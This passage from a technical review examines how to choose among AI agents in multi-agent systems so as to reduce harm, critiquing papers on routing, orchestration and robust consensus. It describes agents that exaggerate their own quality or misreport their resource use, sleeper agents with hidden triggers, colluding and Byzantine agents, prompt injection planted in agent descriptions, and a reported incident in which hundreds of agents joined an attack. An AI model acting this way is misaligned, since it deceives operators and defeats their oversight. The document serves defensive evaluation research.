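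The loss in task score could be much larger on ordinary work. An agent that must quit whenever it cannot rule out negative consequences has a reason to stop at almost any payment or email, and the study did not test clear, routine requests. Before using such an instruction, an operator should test the agent with it on a sample of everyday tasks and count how many the agent abandons. The selector's records should also list quitting separately from success and harm, so that an agent cannot pass a cap just by abandoning its tasks.

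## Keeping the risk estimates from being misled

A cap or penalty works only if the selector's risk estimates are roughly right. But a developer who earns money from each task has a reason to make an agent look better than it is, and an attacker has a reason to get a malicious agent chosen. Estimates can also go wrong by accident, for example when a supplier updates an agent or several agents share a weakness.

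| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exaggerate their own quality | Results fall short of claims, especially for the agents chosen most often | Rely on measured results |
| Names or descriptions sway the selector | Choices change when the labels change but the agents do not | Hide the labels and select on behavior |
| An agent with a good record changes | Recent failures exceed the old rate, or the agent has a new version | Start a new record and re-test |
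| Agents fail together | The same tasks fail whichever agent does them | Add agents built on other models |

### Agents that report their own quality

Some systems let agents advertise a quality score, and the selector sends each task to the agent with the highest one. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) argues that this can be worse than choosing at random. If a few dishonest agents claim higher scores than every honest agent, the selector always picks a dishonest one, while a random choice would sometimes pick a good agent.

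As long as the best agent doesn't understate its quality, the quality lost by choosing another agent can't exceed the largest exaggeration. For example, if the best agent has a true quality of 0.95 and reports it honestly, an agent that adds 0.10 to its own score can report a higher score only if its true quality is above 0.85. The selector therefore loses less than 0.10 by choosing that agent.

Prakash simulated ten agents with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Three exaggerated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, and the other seven were honest. A second, much smaller test gave ten reasoning tasks to Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted Haiku claimed the highest quality.

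| How the selector chose | Average quality in the simulation | Average score with Claude (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| By self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| By true quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In the simulation, trusting the agents' claims did 0.40 worse than the best choice, which is consistent with the size of the exaggerations. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share of dishonest ones and the size of their exaggerations. Self-reports did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 combinations, so the effect is less general than the word "paradox" implies. In most of those 10, at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated moderately or heavily.

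The Claude test adds little evidence. The difference was 0.4 points over ten tasks, and Sonnet was the judge, so it graded its own answers. Always choosing Sonnet also scored no better than choosing at random.

Prakash's remedy is to label every quality score with its source, which may be the agent itself, the system's own record of its past runs, a trusted third party or an external benchmark. The selector can then ignore scores that agents gave themselves. Each score should also apply to a particular skill and carry a date. The simulation shows the remedy's best case, because it used the true qualities as its "attested" scores. Real scores have sampling errors, and somebody has to run the tests and vouch for the results, which Prakash leaves to future work.

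The same argument applies to agents that report their own risk, as in Vassiliades's risk-clearing proposal, because an agent that understates its harm rate gets more work.

### Names that sway the selector

A selector that is a language model may also respond to an agent's name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with TRUSTFORK, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations, such as a poisoned software tool or a web page with planted instructions. In each task, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) has four subagents, one with a harmful private goal and three that serve the user.

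The researchers tested 16 agent systems, each combining an orchestrator model with a harness, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. They changed what the orchestrator could see about each subagent: its model, whether it was a top model or a cheaper one, and whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. These labels could be true, swapped or hidden.

In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool would delete every cache directory if run. The family labels were swapped, and the orchestrator gave the job to an outside subagent that appeared to belong to its own family. Another subagent checked the tool only after the deletion.

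| With family labels | True | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response governed what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Swapping the labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. The paper presents this as its headline result, but the effect on what the system did was much smaller, about 7 percentage points.

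Some of the difference may come from the subagents rather than the labels. In the paper's own examples, the altered labels came with a different group of subagents. Each situation had 63 tasks, exactly the number of combinations of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult, so the researchers could not have tried every label setting with every group.

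The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged over the 16 systems. In the eight systems that Mao and colleagues analysed in most detail, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and 48.8% produced none when it had to consult all four.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses. The table gives their score for harm in the final state, where higher is worse.

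| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

The paper recommends hiding the labels, which improved 20 of 24 measurements, including how often the orchestrator noticed a risk. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, so the evidence that hiding labels prevents harm is weak. Hiding the labels also raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds.

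Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three harnesses. A subagent in these tasks was dangerous because of its instructions, and a genuine label shows only which model it runs on. This result is not evidence against Prakash's attested scores, which describe how well an agent performed, not who made it. An operator who verifies identities should still hide them from the selector unless they help predict risk.

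### Choosing by behavior instead of description

Many selectors also read a short description written by each agent's developer. An attacker can put instructions to the selector in that text, a form of prompt injection. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) presents a selector called ANTAP that prevents this attack by never reading descriptions.

ANTAP first runs every agent on the same 1,000 benchmark questions. A result counts as +1 if the agent answers correctly and makes no unauthorised tool calls. It counts as −1 if the answer is wrong or the agent uses a tool without permission. An existing language model turns each question into a vector q, and ANTAP finds the weights w for each agent that minimise

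Σ (y − w · q)² + λ|w|²

Here y is the agent's result on a question, and the λ term keeps the weights small so that a few odd results do not dominate. For a new request with vector z, each agent's score is w · z, and the agent with the highest score gets the task.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the vectors have only two entries, with (1, 0) for a history question and (0, 1) for a security question. An agent answers nine of ten history questions correctly but makes an unauthorised tool call on all ten security questions. With λ = 1, its weights are 8/11 = 0.73 for history and −10/11 = −0.91 for security. A request that mixes the two subjects, (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.6 × 0.73 − 0.8 × 0.91 = −0.29. The agent can still get history questions but will lose mixed requests to any agent with a higher score.

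The main test used four ordinary agents and a malicious one whose description contained a prompt injection. The table gives the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Selector | Malicious agent chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, which reads descriptions | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| EmbedLLM, an earlier learned selector | 5.8% | 46.3% |
| ANTAP | 0.2% | 65.1% |

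The comparison with AutoGen is somewhat unfair because AutoGen's selector ran on a model with only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might resist more of these attacks. The malicious agent also answered every question wrong, which made it easier to avoid for any selector that used test results. The principle is still sound, since text that never reaches the selector cannot influence it, though a user can influence ANTAP through the wording of a request.

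The scoring does not distinguish an agent that answers 30% of questions wrongly from one that answers everything correctly but makes unauthorised tool calls in 30% of cases, which is a drawback when selecting by risk. Alsheich and colleagues point out that an operator can define success differently. The operator could fit one set of weights for correct answers and another for unauthorised calls, and then cap the second.

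### When a good record stops being a guide

A past record predicts future risk only while the agent and its tasks stay much the same. A developer may replace an agent's model without renaming the agent, and Prakash notes that even verified scores then become outdated. Performance can also fall when the tasks change. *Good Enough is Better*, which proposes a more cautious way to combine several agents' answers, describes this decline as unpredictable.

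A long record makes a change in an agent's failure rate harder to see. Suppose an agent failed in 2 of 200 runs before an update raised its true failure rate to 10%. If it then fails in 2 of the next 20 runs, its failure rate over all 220 runs is still only about 1.8%.

| Runs counted | Failures / runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 / 220 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Since the update | 2 / 20 | 10% | 28.3% |

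Even the cautious upper bound is less than half the true rate when it is calculated from all the runs. The operator should therefore start a new record whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change.

If a supplier does not announce changes, the operator has to look for them in the results. An agent that still failed at its old rate of 1% would have only a 1.7% chance of two or more failures in 20 runs, so two or more failures are a warning sign. However, this check would miss a change to a 10% failure rate 39% of the time, and a pool of 20 unchanged agents would have a 29% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

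Sleeper agents also have a good record until their trigger appears. Alsheich and colleagues tested ANTAP against five versions of a sleeper agent. On questions with the trigger, ANTAP chose the sleeper 0.3% to 2.4% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for AutoGen. However, half of the questions ANTAP learned from contained the trigger. A real operator would not know the trigger, so the sleeper's record would look clean.

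The researchers checked this by training ANTAP only on questions without the trigger, and it still chose the sleeper less than 5% of the time. But the sleeper ran on an old model that answered about 33% of those questions correctly, while the best ordinary agent answered about 71%, so ANTAP could avoid the sleeper for its low accuracy alone. A capable sleeper would have scored well, and this experiment gives no reason to think that ANTAP would reject it.

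To register a new or changed agent, ANTAP has to run it on about 1,000 questions, although the rest of the calculation takes almost no time. Re-testing 20 agents once a month would take 240,000 runs a year, which would cost $12,000 at a hypothetical five cents per run, including marking. Re-testing an agent only after a change or a warning sign would cost less. Even if none of the 1,000 runs causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still 0.3%, and it applies only to tasks like those in the test. Mixing a few test tasks into ordinary work at random times makes it harder for an agent to behave well only when somebody is testing it.

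### Agents that fail together

Choosing among several candidates gives little protection if they all have the same weakness. Suppose two candidates for the same role each fail in 5% of tasks, and their failures have the 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found between agents on one model. Both then fail in 4.7% of tasks, so if a selector replaces the first agent after a failure, the second will also fail about 95% of the time. If their failures were independent, the second would fail only 5% of the time.

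Agents that can influence one another can go wrong together even if they don't share a model. In an extreme case described in METR's August 2026 report (quoted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other joined the July attack on Hugging Face.

TRUSTFORK also suggests that a second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different model family. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from the same family, compared with 3.3% after one from another family. These figures measure how the orchestrator reacted to corrections, not how often the subagents made the same mistake. Consulting more subagents can also add support for the risky response. When orchestrators had to consult all four, the share of tasks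 with evidence against the risky response rose from 16.2% to 35.2%, but the share with evidence for it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%.

To detect shared failure, an operator can give every candidate the same tasks and count how often they fail together. If they nearly always fail together, adding a slightly worse agent on a different model may protect the team more than adding another good one on the same model. Models from different companies can also share weaknesses, so they still need to be tested this way.

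### Combining answers when some agents are bad

No selector will avoid every bad agent, so the team should be able to tolerate a few. Lee and colleagues designed their filtering method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), for this purpose. Each agent drops at most F of the lowest-scoring answers, and only those it scores below its own. It ignores the confidence other agents report, so a malicious agent gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

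Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent drops the last three and uses the others to revise its answer. It would still use a wrong answer that was convincing enough to score 0.9.

Lee and colleagues set two conditions for the method:

- Each reliable agent has at most F bad neighbours.
- The agents have enough connections. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group.

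The second condition keeps the network from splitting. An agent with four neighbours outside its group can drop three of them and still receive an answer from the fourth. Seven agents that all talk to each other meet this condition for F = 3, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside the group.

If both conditions hold, a reliable agent keeps only answers that score at least as high as the lowest score it would give to any reliable agent's answer. This doesn't guarantee that the answers it keeps are correct, because an agent that judges answers poorly can drop good ones and keep bad ones.

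Lee and colleagues compared SAC with an earlier method that relies on reported confidence. Each team had seven connected agents, four of them strong and honest. The other three were two weaker honest agents and one malicious agent in the first three tests below, and all malicious in the last. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion.

| Mathematics benchmark | Trusting reported confidence | SAC |
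|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC prevented the collapse, but in three of the four tests the strong agents ended slightly less accurate than they began. On HMMT-25, the four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion, so a majority vote of all seven agents would have been right every time. The discussion only gave the malicious agents a chance to mislead the others. The discussion is also expensive, since seven agents and six rounds require 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question. An operator should compare any such method with a plain vote before adopting it.

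The evidence also covers only teams of seven or nine agents, one kind of malicious behavior, and questions with a definite answer. Another problem is that agents can fail together, while the method assumes a limit, F, on the number of bad agents. If five of seven agents run on the same model, the number of bad agents goes from zero to five when that model gets a question wrong, and no setting of F can handle five bad agents in a team of seven.

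### Capping what one agent can do

A simpler protection is to limit each agent's weight in the final decision. If one of five agents has earned 60% of the weight through a good record and then turns malicious, it decides every vote alone. With a cap of 20% per agent, it needs at least two others to vote with it. A group of k malicious agents cannot win a yes-or-no vote by themselves if k times the cap is below 50%. Agents that run on the same model should also have a joint cap, because a fault they share could otherwise still decide the vote.

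Like compromise, a cap can waste an expert's knowledge. If the agent with 60% of the weight is the only one that knows the answer, the cap lets four uninformed agents outvote it. A cap therefore makes most sense when giving a wrong answer could do much more harm than missing a right one.

In *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, Wang, Shen and colleagues aim to guarantee such a limit mathematically. Their framework, SRLA, assigns each task to selected agents and weights their answers. It limits the "price of anarchy", a game theory term for how much worse the overall result becomes when participants pursue their own interests instead of coordinating. The researchers argue that this also caps the worst influence any single agent can have.

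An operator would still need to turn this into a limit on harm. Suppose the best possible coordination gives a total loss of 3 and the price of anarchy is at most 2. The total loss can then reach 6, and the operator cannot tell from the bound alone how much of that loss one compromised agent could cause, or whether it includes leaked data.

Limits on votes also don't restrain an agent that can act by itself. In TRUSTFORK, after a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. When all four subagents responded and one contradicted the risky response, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came after. The most useful limits therefore apply before an agent acts, such as a spending limit or a list of files it may change.

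Prakash proposes "delegation contracts" that set a budget, a deadline and safety rules for each task. As designed, the system checks the budget and the deadline only when the result comes back, and an agent can misreport how much it has used. A payment system or file server that refuses unauthorised requests would enforce these limits more reliably.

### Limiting the selector's own power

The selector can be biased even if nobody attacks it. In TRUSTFORK's mixed teams, the subagent that was actually from the orchestrator's model family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an equal share. A selector can also steer a decision by leaving out a good candidate or describing one candidate more favourably than the others, even if every option it presents complies with the rules.

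de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, propose to divide the selector's job so that no language model controls all of it. Both work at the bank Grupo Santander, and their test cases involve choosing among AI agents for financial work. The process has four steps:

1. A fixed program draws up the list of candidates, so the model cannot leave one out.
2. The model scores each candidate on several measures and gives reasons for and against it.
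3. Another fixed program removes candidates that break a rule or score too low, keeps a variety of types, and holds a weighted lottery among the rest. The system fixes the random numbers before scoring but reveals them only afterwards.
4. A final check blocks the result if required information is missing, and shows the remaining options in random order.

The scoring model can influence the outcome through its scores and reasons, but it should not be able to guarantee one. The researchers tested this on 15 tasks with five kinds of attack by the scoring model. With all the protections in place, the attacks still succeeded in 45.3% of runs. Across all the versions tested, two kinds of score manipulation succeeded in 83.3% and 74.8% of runs, and slanted reasons succeeded in 30.0%. Attempts to influence the order of the options never succeeded.

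The most favoured candidate also remained very likely to appear. Its chance of inclusion exceeded an equal share by 0.814 on average, where 0 would mean no candidate had an advantage. The researchers say they aimed to prevent a guaranteed outcome, not to give every candidate the same chance, but a candidate that appears in more than 81% of runs is close to guaranteed.

The researchers tested the protections by removing them one at a time. Without the rule on variety, the attack success rate rose from 45.3% to 57.3%. Revealing the random numbers to the model in advance left the rate at 45.3%, although the paper says this measurably increased vulnerability. The researchers acknowledge they ran few trials, used a small pool and proved no formal guarantees, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

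The division of work is still useful because a fixed list of candidates prevents the selector from hiding one. The scores are the weak point, and harm rates measured from the system's own logs would be harder to manipulate than a model's ratings. The lottery lowers the average task score. If it picks the best agent (0.90) 60% of the time and two others (0.85 and 0.80) 20% each, the average falls to 0.87. But it also gives agents with short records some of the runs they need, provided that the program first removes every candidate above the harm cap.

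The fixed programs also shift power to whoever writes their rules. That person can favour an agent by choosing a threshold or category as effectively as a model can by choosing scores. To make such favouritism visible, an operator can log the full list of candidates, their scores and the rules in force for every decision, and have someone outside the selector's team rerun a sample of the decisions.

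## Testing whether selection reduces harm

A selector reduces harm only if it leads to fewer harmful runs than a simpler way of choosing agents. To test this, an operator first defines harm, then builds a pool that includes known bad agents, fixes which simpler methods will serve as baselines, and separates the selection data from the test data. The operator then runs the test and reports harm and task score together. The order matters because choices made after seeing the results can bias the test in the selector's favour.

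### Defining harm before the runs

A usable definition of harm specifies an event that evaluators can confirm from the system's logs, such as "a customer record reached an address outside the company". It also has to specify the denominator of the harm rate, because a selector that defers half of all requests can halve the harm per request without changing the harm per completed task.

Measured harm also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) ran the same 50 requests three times and reported both the average success rate of the attacks and the share of requests where at least one of three attempts succeeded. Both measures showed a large loss of safety for DrugAgent running on GPT-5.2, but the size of the loss differed between them. If an attack works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the first measure gives 30%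 and the second gives 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore make the same system look safer or more dangerous.

### Measuring harm without the selector's own score

The agent with the lowest risk estimate often has that estimate by chance, as in the earlier example of 20 equally risky agents. A test that measured harm with the selector's own estimates would therefore show an improvement even if the chosen agent caused as much harm as the others. Jamshidi evaluated SGTO-MAS using the system's own trust, risk and decision scores, so the evaluation can't show that the system prevents harm.

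Pan and colleagues had a subtler form of the problem when they tested TAS, their method for checking the steps of a workflow. They ran the same workflow under TAS and four other defences, recorded a risk cost for each step, and drew a "tail curve" for each method. The horizontal axis is a probability, and the vertical axis is the cost that the method exceeds with that probability. The height of the curve at a probability of α is the VaR at α, and its average height between 0 and α is the CVaR at α. Agent A in the first section has a loss of 10 in one run out of 20, so its curve would be at 10 up to a probability of 5% and then drop to 0. Agent B's curve would be flat at 0.6.

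With all four models shown, the curves for the other defences rose steeply at the left, where the rare, high-risk cases lie, while the curve for TAS stayed low. But TAS appears to have been evaluated with the same scorer that it uses to decide which steps to block. The paper describes only one scorer, which combines fixed rules with a rating from GPT-5 mini, and says that the tail curves use "the same risk scorer". The rules raise a step's risk score if, for example, the tool's name contains "transfer" or its input contains an outside email address. Every method was evaluated with this scorer, but only TAS could use it to avoid high-scoring steps. The curves therefore show that TAS keeps its own measure of risk low, but they are not evidence that it reduces harm.

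The paper's figures for the scorer's accuracy don't settle the matter, because they measure how the whole system performed rather than how often the scorer was right. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use under attack, the paper reports a false-positive rate of 36.68% and a false-negative rate of 3.93% for TAS with GPT-4o. The first is exactly the share of ordinary tasks that TAS failed to complete, and the second is exactly the share of attacks that succeeded. By the same calculation, the system with no defence has a false-positive rate of 43.26%, although it flags nothing.

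Attack success rates are better evidence because they measure outcomes instead of adding up the scorer's costs. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, TAS cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 3.9% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 56.7% to 63.3%. Against backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger sets off the harmful behavior, it cut the average success rate from 85.2% to 35.2%. Before anyone relies on these results, they need to check whether the experiments filled in an optional field in the scorer's prompt for the attacker's goal. If so, the scorer had information that no deployed system would have.

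When the operator cannot establish harm from logs alone, they need a judge, and judges disagree. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the verdicts of several LLM judges on the same answers correlated only moderately, even between judges of the same style. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the safety ranking of models depended on whether GPT-5.5 judged all of them or each model was rated only by judges from other providers. The operator should use at least two judges that come from different providers and are not part of the selector, and have people label a sample.

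### Building a pool with known bad agents

The experimenter must know which agents in the pool are bad, but this information must be hidden from the selector. AutoTransform and AutoInject, the tools from the experiments with planted errors, can turn sound agents into faulty ones. For malicious agents, *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides 300 adversarial cases and 100 harmless tasks. The adversarial cases cover education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each field has a team of four agents and ten cases for each of six attacks.

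| Attack | How it works | Bad team member |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request contains a malicious instruction | No |
| Impersonation | The request claims the authority of someone trusted | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | A tool returns text with a malicious instruction | No |
| Byzantine agent | One agent gives false or useless results | Yes |
| Colluding agents | Agents cooperate towards a harmful goal | Yes |
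| Contradicting agents | Two agents with similar jobs give conflicting information | Yes |

In the last three attacks, which make up half of the cases, the researchers add malicious instructions to the agents' standing instructions to test whether a selector can keep a bad agent off the team. The other three attacks test whether it can keep dangerous requests away from vulnerable agents, but only if the agents differ in vulnerability. With one of the frameworks tested, direct injection succeeded in 70% to 94% of cases for all ten models, so switching models would help little.

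The results for colluding agents also show why harm must be defined first. Kavathekar and colleagues count this attack as successful only if all the colluding agents carry out their part. By that rule, it succeeded in 6% of cases for a team of GPT-4o agents that took turns in a fixed order, but at least one colluding agent used its malicious tool in 48%. If that tool deletes records or sends them to an outsider, it causes harm even if the agent's accomplice fails.

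TAMAS uses fixed teams, so to test selection the operator has to add a sound alternative for every role that a bad agent fills. People should also check GPT-4o's verdicts on bad team members, which are its least reliable. TAMAS compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 140 logs, using the F1 score, which is high only when a judge finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The score was 100% for both kinds of prompt injection but 80% for Byzantine agents and 75% for contradicting agents.

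The pool of agents should also vary. One version should contain no bad agents, to measure how much the selector lowers performance when there is no harm to prevent. At least one kind of attack should appear only in the test, because a selector that has learned to recognise a particular attack may miss a new one.

### Choosing the baselines

Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good result. The following figures are invented.

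| Way of choosing | Task score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random team | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| All agents | 0.84 | 3.6% |
| Best single agent | 0.82 | 2.2% |
| Highest average score | 0.87 | 2.8% |
| Risk selector | 0.85 | 1.0% |
| Selector that knows the truth | 0.86 | 0.4% |

Comparing the selector's team with a random team shows what the risk estimates contribute. Both teams must have the same size and roles, otherwise a rule such as "always include a verifier" could explain the difference. Comparing the selector's team with the full set of agents shows whether it's worth leaving any of them out.

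Complicated selectors often fail to beat a baseline as simple as giving every task to the best single agent. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routers, which assign queries to models, on 21 datasets and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably outperform a simple baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers on a single shared data split and found that they scored about the same, well below the best possible result. Both papers measured accuracy rather than harm, but selecting by risk is at least as hard, because harmful runs are rarer than wrong answers.

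Comparing the risk selector with one that chooses agents by average task score isolates the effect of considering risk, because either selector may reduce harm simply by avoiding incompetent agents. In the table, the risk selector causes 1.8 percentage points less harm than choosing by average score, but its task score is 2 points lower.

A selector with perfect knowledge gives the largest reduction in harm that selection can achieve. It lowers the harm rate from 3.0% under random choice to 0.4%, a reduction of 2.6 percentage points. The risk selector achieves 2.0 of those points. Removing the last 0.4% requires better agents or tighter permissions, because even a perfect selector can't prevent it.

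"Knowing the truth" has to mean knowing each agent's true harm rate on each kind of request, not how each run turned out. Chen (2026) explains the difference in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* Many benchmarks count a question as solvable if any model's recorded answer was correct. When answers vary from run to run, this gives credit for luck. If ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering correctly, at least one succeeds 65% of the time, but a selector that must choose one model in advance succeeds only 10% of the time. Likewise, if three agents each independently cause harm in 10% of runs, a selector that picks a harmless run in hindsight whenever there is one has a harm rate of 0.1%, while any selector that must choose in advance has a harm rate of 10%.

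A hindsight result based on one run per agent also depends heavily on chance. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that this result ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% for one pair of models, depending on which of 30 stored answers the calculation used. To estimate true harm rates, the experimenter has to run each agent many times.

Even when luck plays no part, a selector has only the request to go on, which may not show which agent will do well. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four benchmarks. Selecting models in hindsight beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best practical router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain.

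### Separating selection data from test data

The operator uses selection data to estimate each agent's risk, set thresholds and identify the best single agent. The test data must stay unopened until all three are final. Shihab and colleagues split every dataset in half and opened the test half once.

Choosing the best single agent on the test data overstates that agent's performance, because luck helps it to come first. This biases the comparison against the selector and makes the usual confidence interval too narrow. In one of Shihab and colleagues' comparisons, the hindsight selector led the best model by 9.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, but it widened to 1.6 to 18.1 points after accounting for the choice of the best of eight models.

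Using the same data to choose an agent and to score that choice can overstate a selector's benefit. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined this problem for a different choice, how many times to sample a model's answer to each problem. An ideal rule appeared to gain 14 to 17 points when the same samples were used to choose the number and to score the result. The paper estimates that 10 to 14 points is more realistic.

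Requests that share a template or source document belong on the same side of the division. Otherwise the selector may recognise a test attack because it has already seen a slightly reworded version. A selector that updates trust scores during use can keep doing so during the test, but only from feedback it would receive in real use, not from the experimenter's labels.

### How many runs a test needs

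Harm is rare, so a test needs many runs to measure a change in it. For two harm rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of runs with each method (each "arm" of the test) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance: if the methods are equally harmful, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For harm rates of 3% and 1%,

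n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0099) / 0.02² = 766

so the test needs about 770 runs per arm. It would be likely to record about 23 harmful runs in one arm and 8 in the other. With only 250 runs per arm, it would miss the difference almost two-thirds of the time.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Runs per arm | Expected harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 59 | 18 and 6 |
| 3% and 1% | 766 | 23 and 8 |
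| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

If the operator compares the selector with five baselines and divides the 5% significance level among them, the required number of runs per arm rises from 766 to 1,139. Repeating the same requests also raises the number, because repeated runs add less information than new requests. With five runs of each request and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the test needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the original 766 runs, or about 2,300 per arm.

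Giving both methods the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed, because the comparison then depends only on requests where one method causes harm and the other doesn't. If 0.8% of requests cause harm with both methods, about 470 requests are enough to distinguish a 3% harm rate from a 1% rate. Measuring task score also requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent.

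A result with no harmful runs is also weaker evidence when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result should lower the odds of one harm rate over another half as large. After 520 harmless runs, the odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were, while the odds of 0.1% over 0.05% fall only to about three-quarters. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

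The table suggests that tests need fewer runs when they use attacks that often provoke harm. If bad agents obey an attack in 30% of runs and good ones in 10%, a test of two fixed agents needs only 59 runs of each. Kaur points out that the difference between the rates is what matters. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones does little to distinguish them, despite its high success rate. Testers also have to convert the rate of provoked harm into a rate for ordinary work, using an estimate of how often such attacks occur.

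### Reporting harm and task score together

A single score that combines safety and usefulness can hide a poor trade-off between them. The Effective Robustness Score in TAMAS, for example, is the harmonic mean of a safety score and the share of required tools that the system uses correctly on harmless tasks. A system that scores 66 on both measures gets 66, but so does one that scores 50 on safety and 97 on harmless tasks, which most operators would consider less safe.

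Refusals can also raise the score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two smallest models tested, had the highest score in the study, 80.7, and Kavathekar and colleagues attribute its good scores in that framework largely to its high refusal rate. The model also used 72% of the required tools on harmless tasks, so it was not refusing everything, but readers can see this only from the separate figures. A report on a selector should list the harm rate, the task score and the deferral rate for every baseline, each with a confidence interval.

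### SafeRoute-MAS: a careful test and what it missed

Xue, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *SafeRoute-MAS*, for the related problem of selecting messages instead of agents. Two to five specialist agents each send a message proposing an answer to a science problem. SafeRoute-MAS either passes on all the messages or deletes one, and another model, the integrator, reads those that remain and writes the final answer.

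Deleting a misleading message can rescue a wrong answer, and deleting a useful one can spoil a right answer. For each message, a small statistical model estimates the probability of both, and SafeRoute-MAS calculates

score = probability of rescuing the answer − 2 × probability of spoiling it

It deletes the highest-scoring message if the score is above a threshold. A harmful deletion here is one that spoils an answer, so the study offers a useful method but does not show that selection prevents leaks or attacks.

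The researchers used a dataset that records each team's final answer with all its messages and with each message removed. They divided 6,663 problems into 60% for training, 20% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing, and kept all teams that worked on the same problem in the same part. They fixed the method, the threshold and the standard for success before looking at the test part. To meet the standard, the method had to make at least 100 deletions across 50 problems, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of deletions that spoil an answer had to be at most 5%.

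The sealed part held 5,328 teams. With all messages kept, 74.89% of their answers were correct.

| Rule for deleting a message | Gain in accuracy (points) | Answers rescued / spoiled | Upper limit on harmful deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRoute-MAS | 1.80 | 164 / 68 | 3.61% |
| From the least confident agent | 1.75 | 205 / 112 | 6.14% |
| Least complete | 1.24 | 142 / 76 | 4.34% |
| Longest | 1.22 | 145 / 80 | 4.50% |
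| Minority answer | 0.62 | 164 / 131 | 7.28% |
| Random (average of 100 trials) | 0.87 | 122 / 76 | n/a |
| Knowing every outcome | 9.40 | 501 / 0 | 0% |

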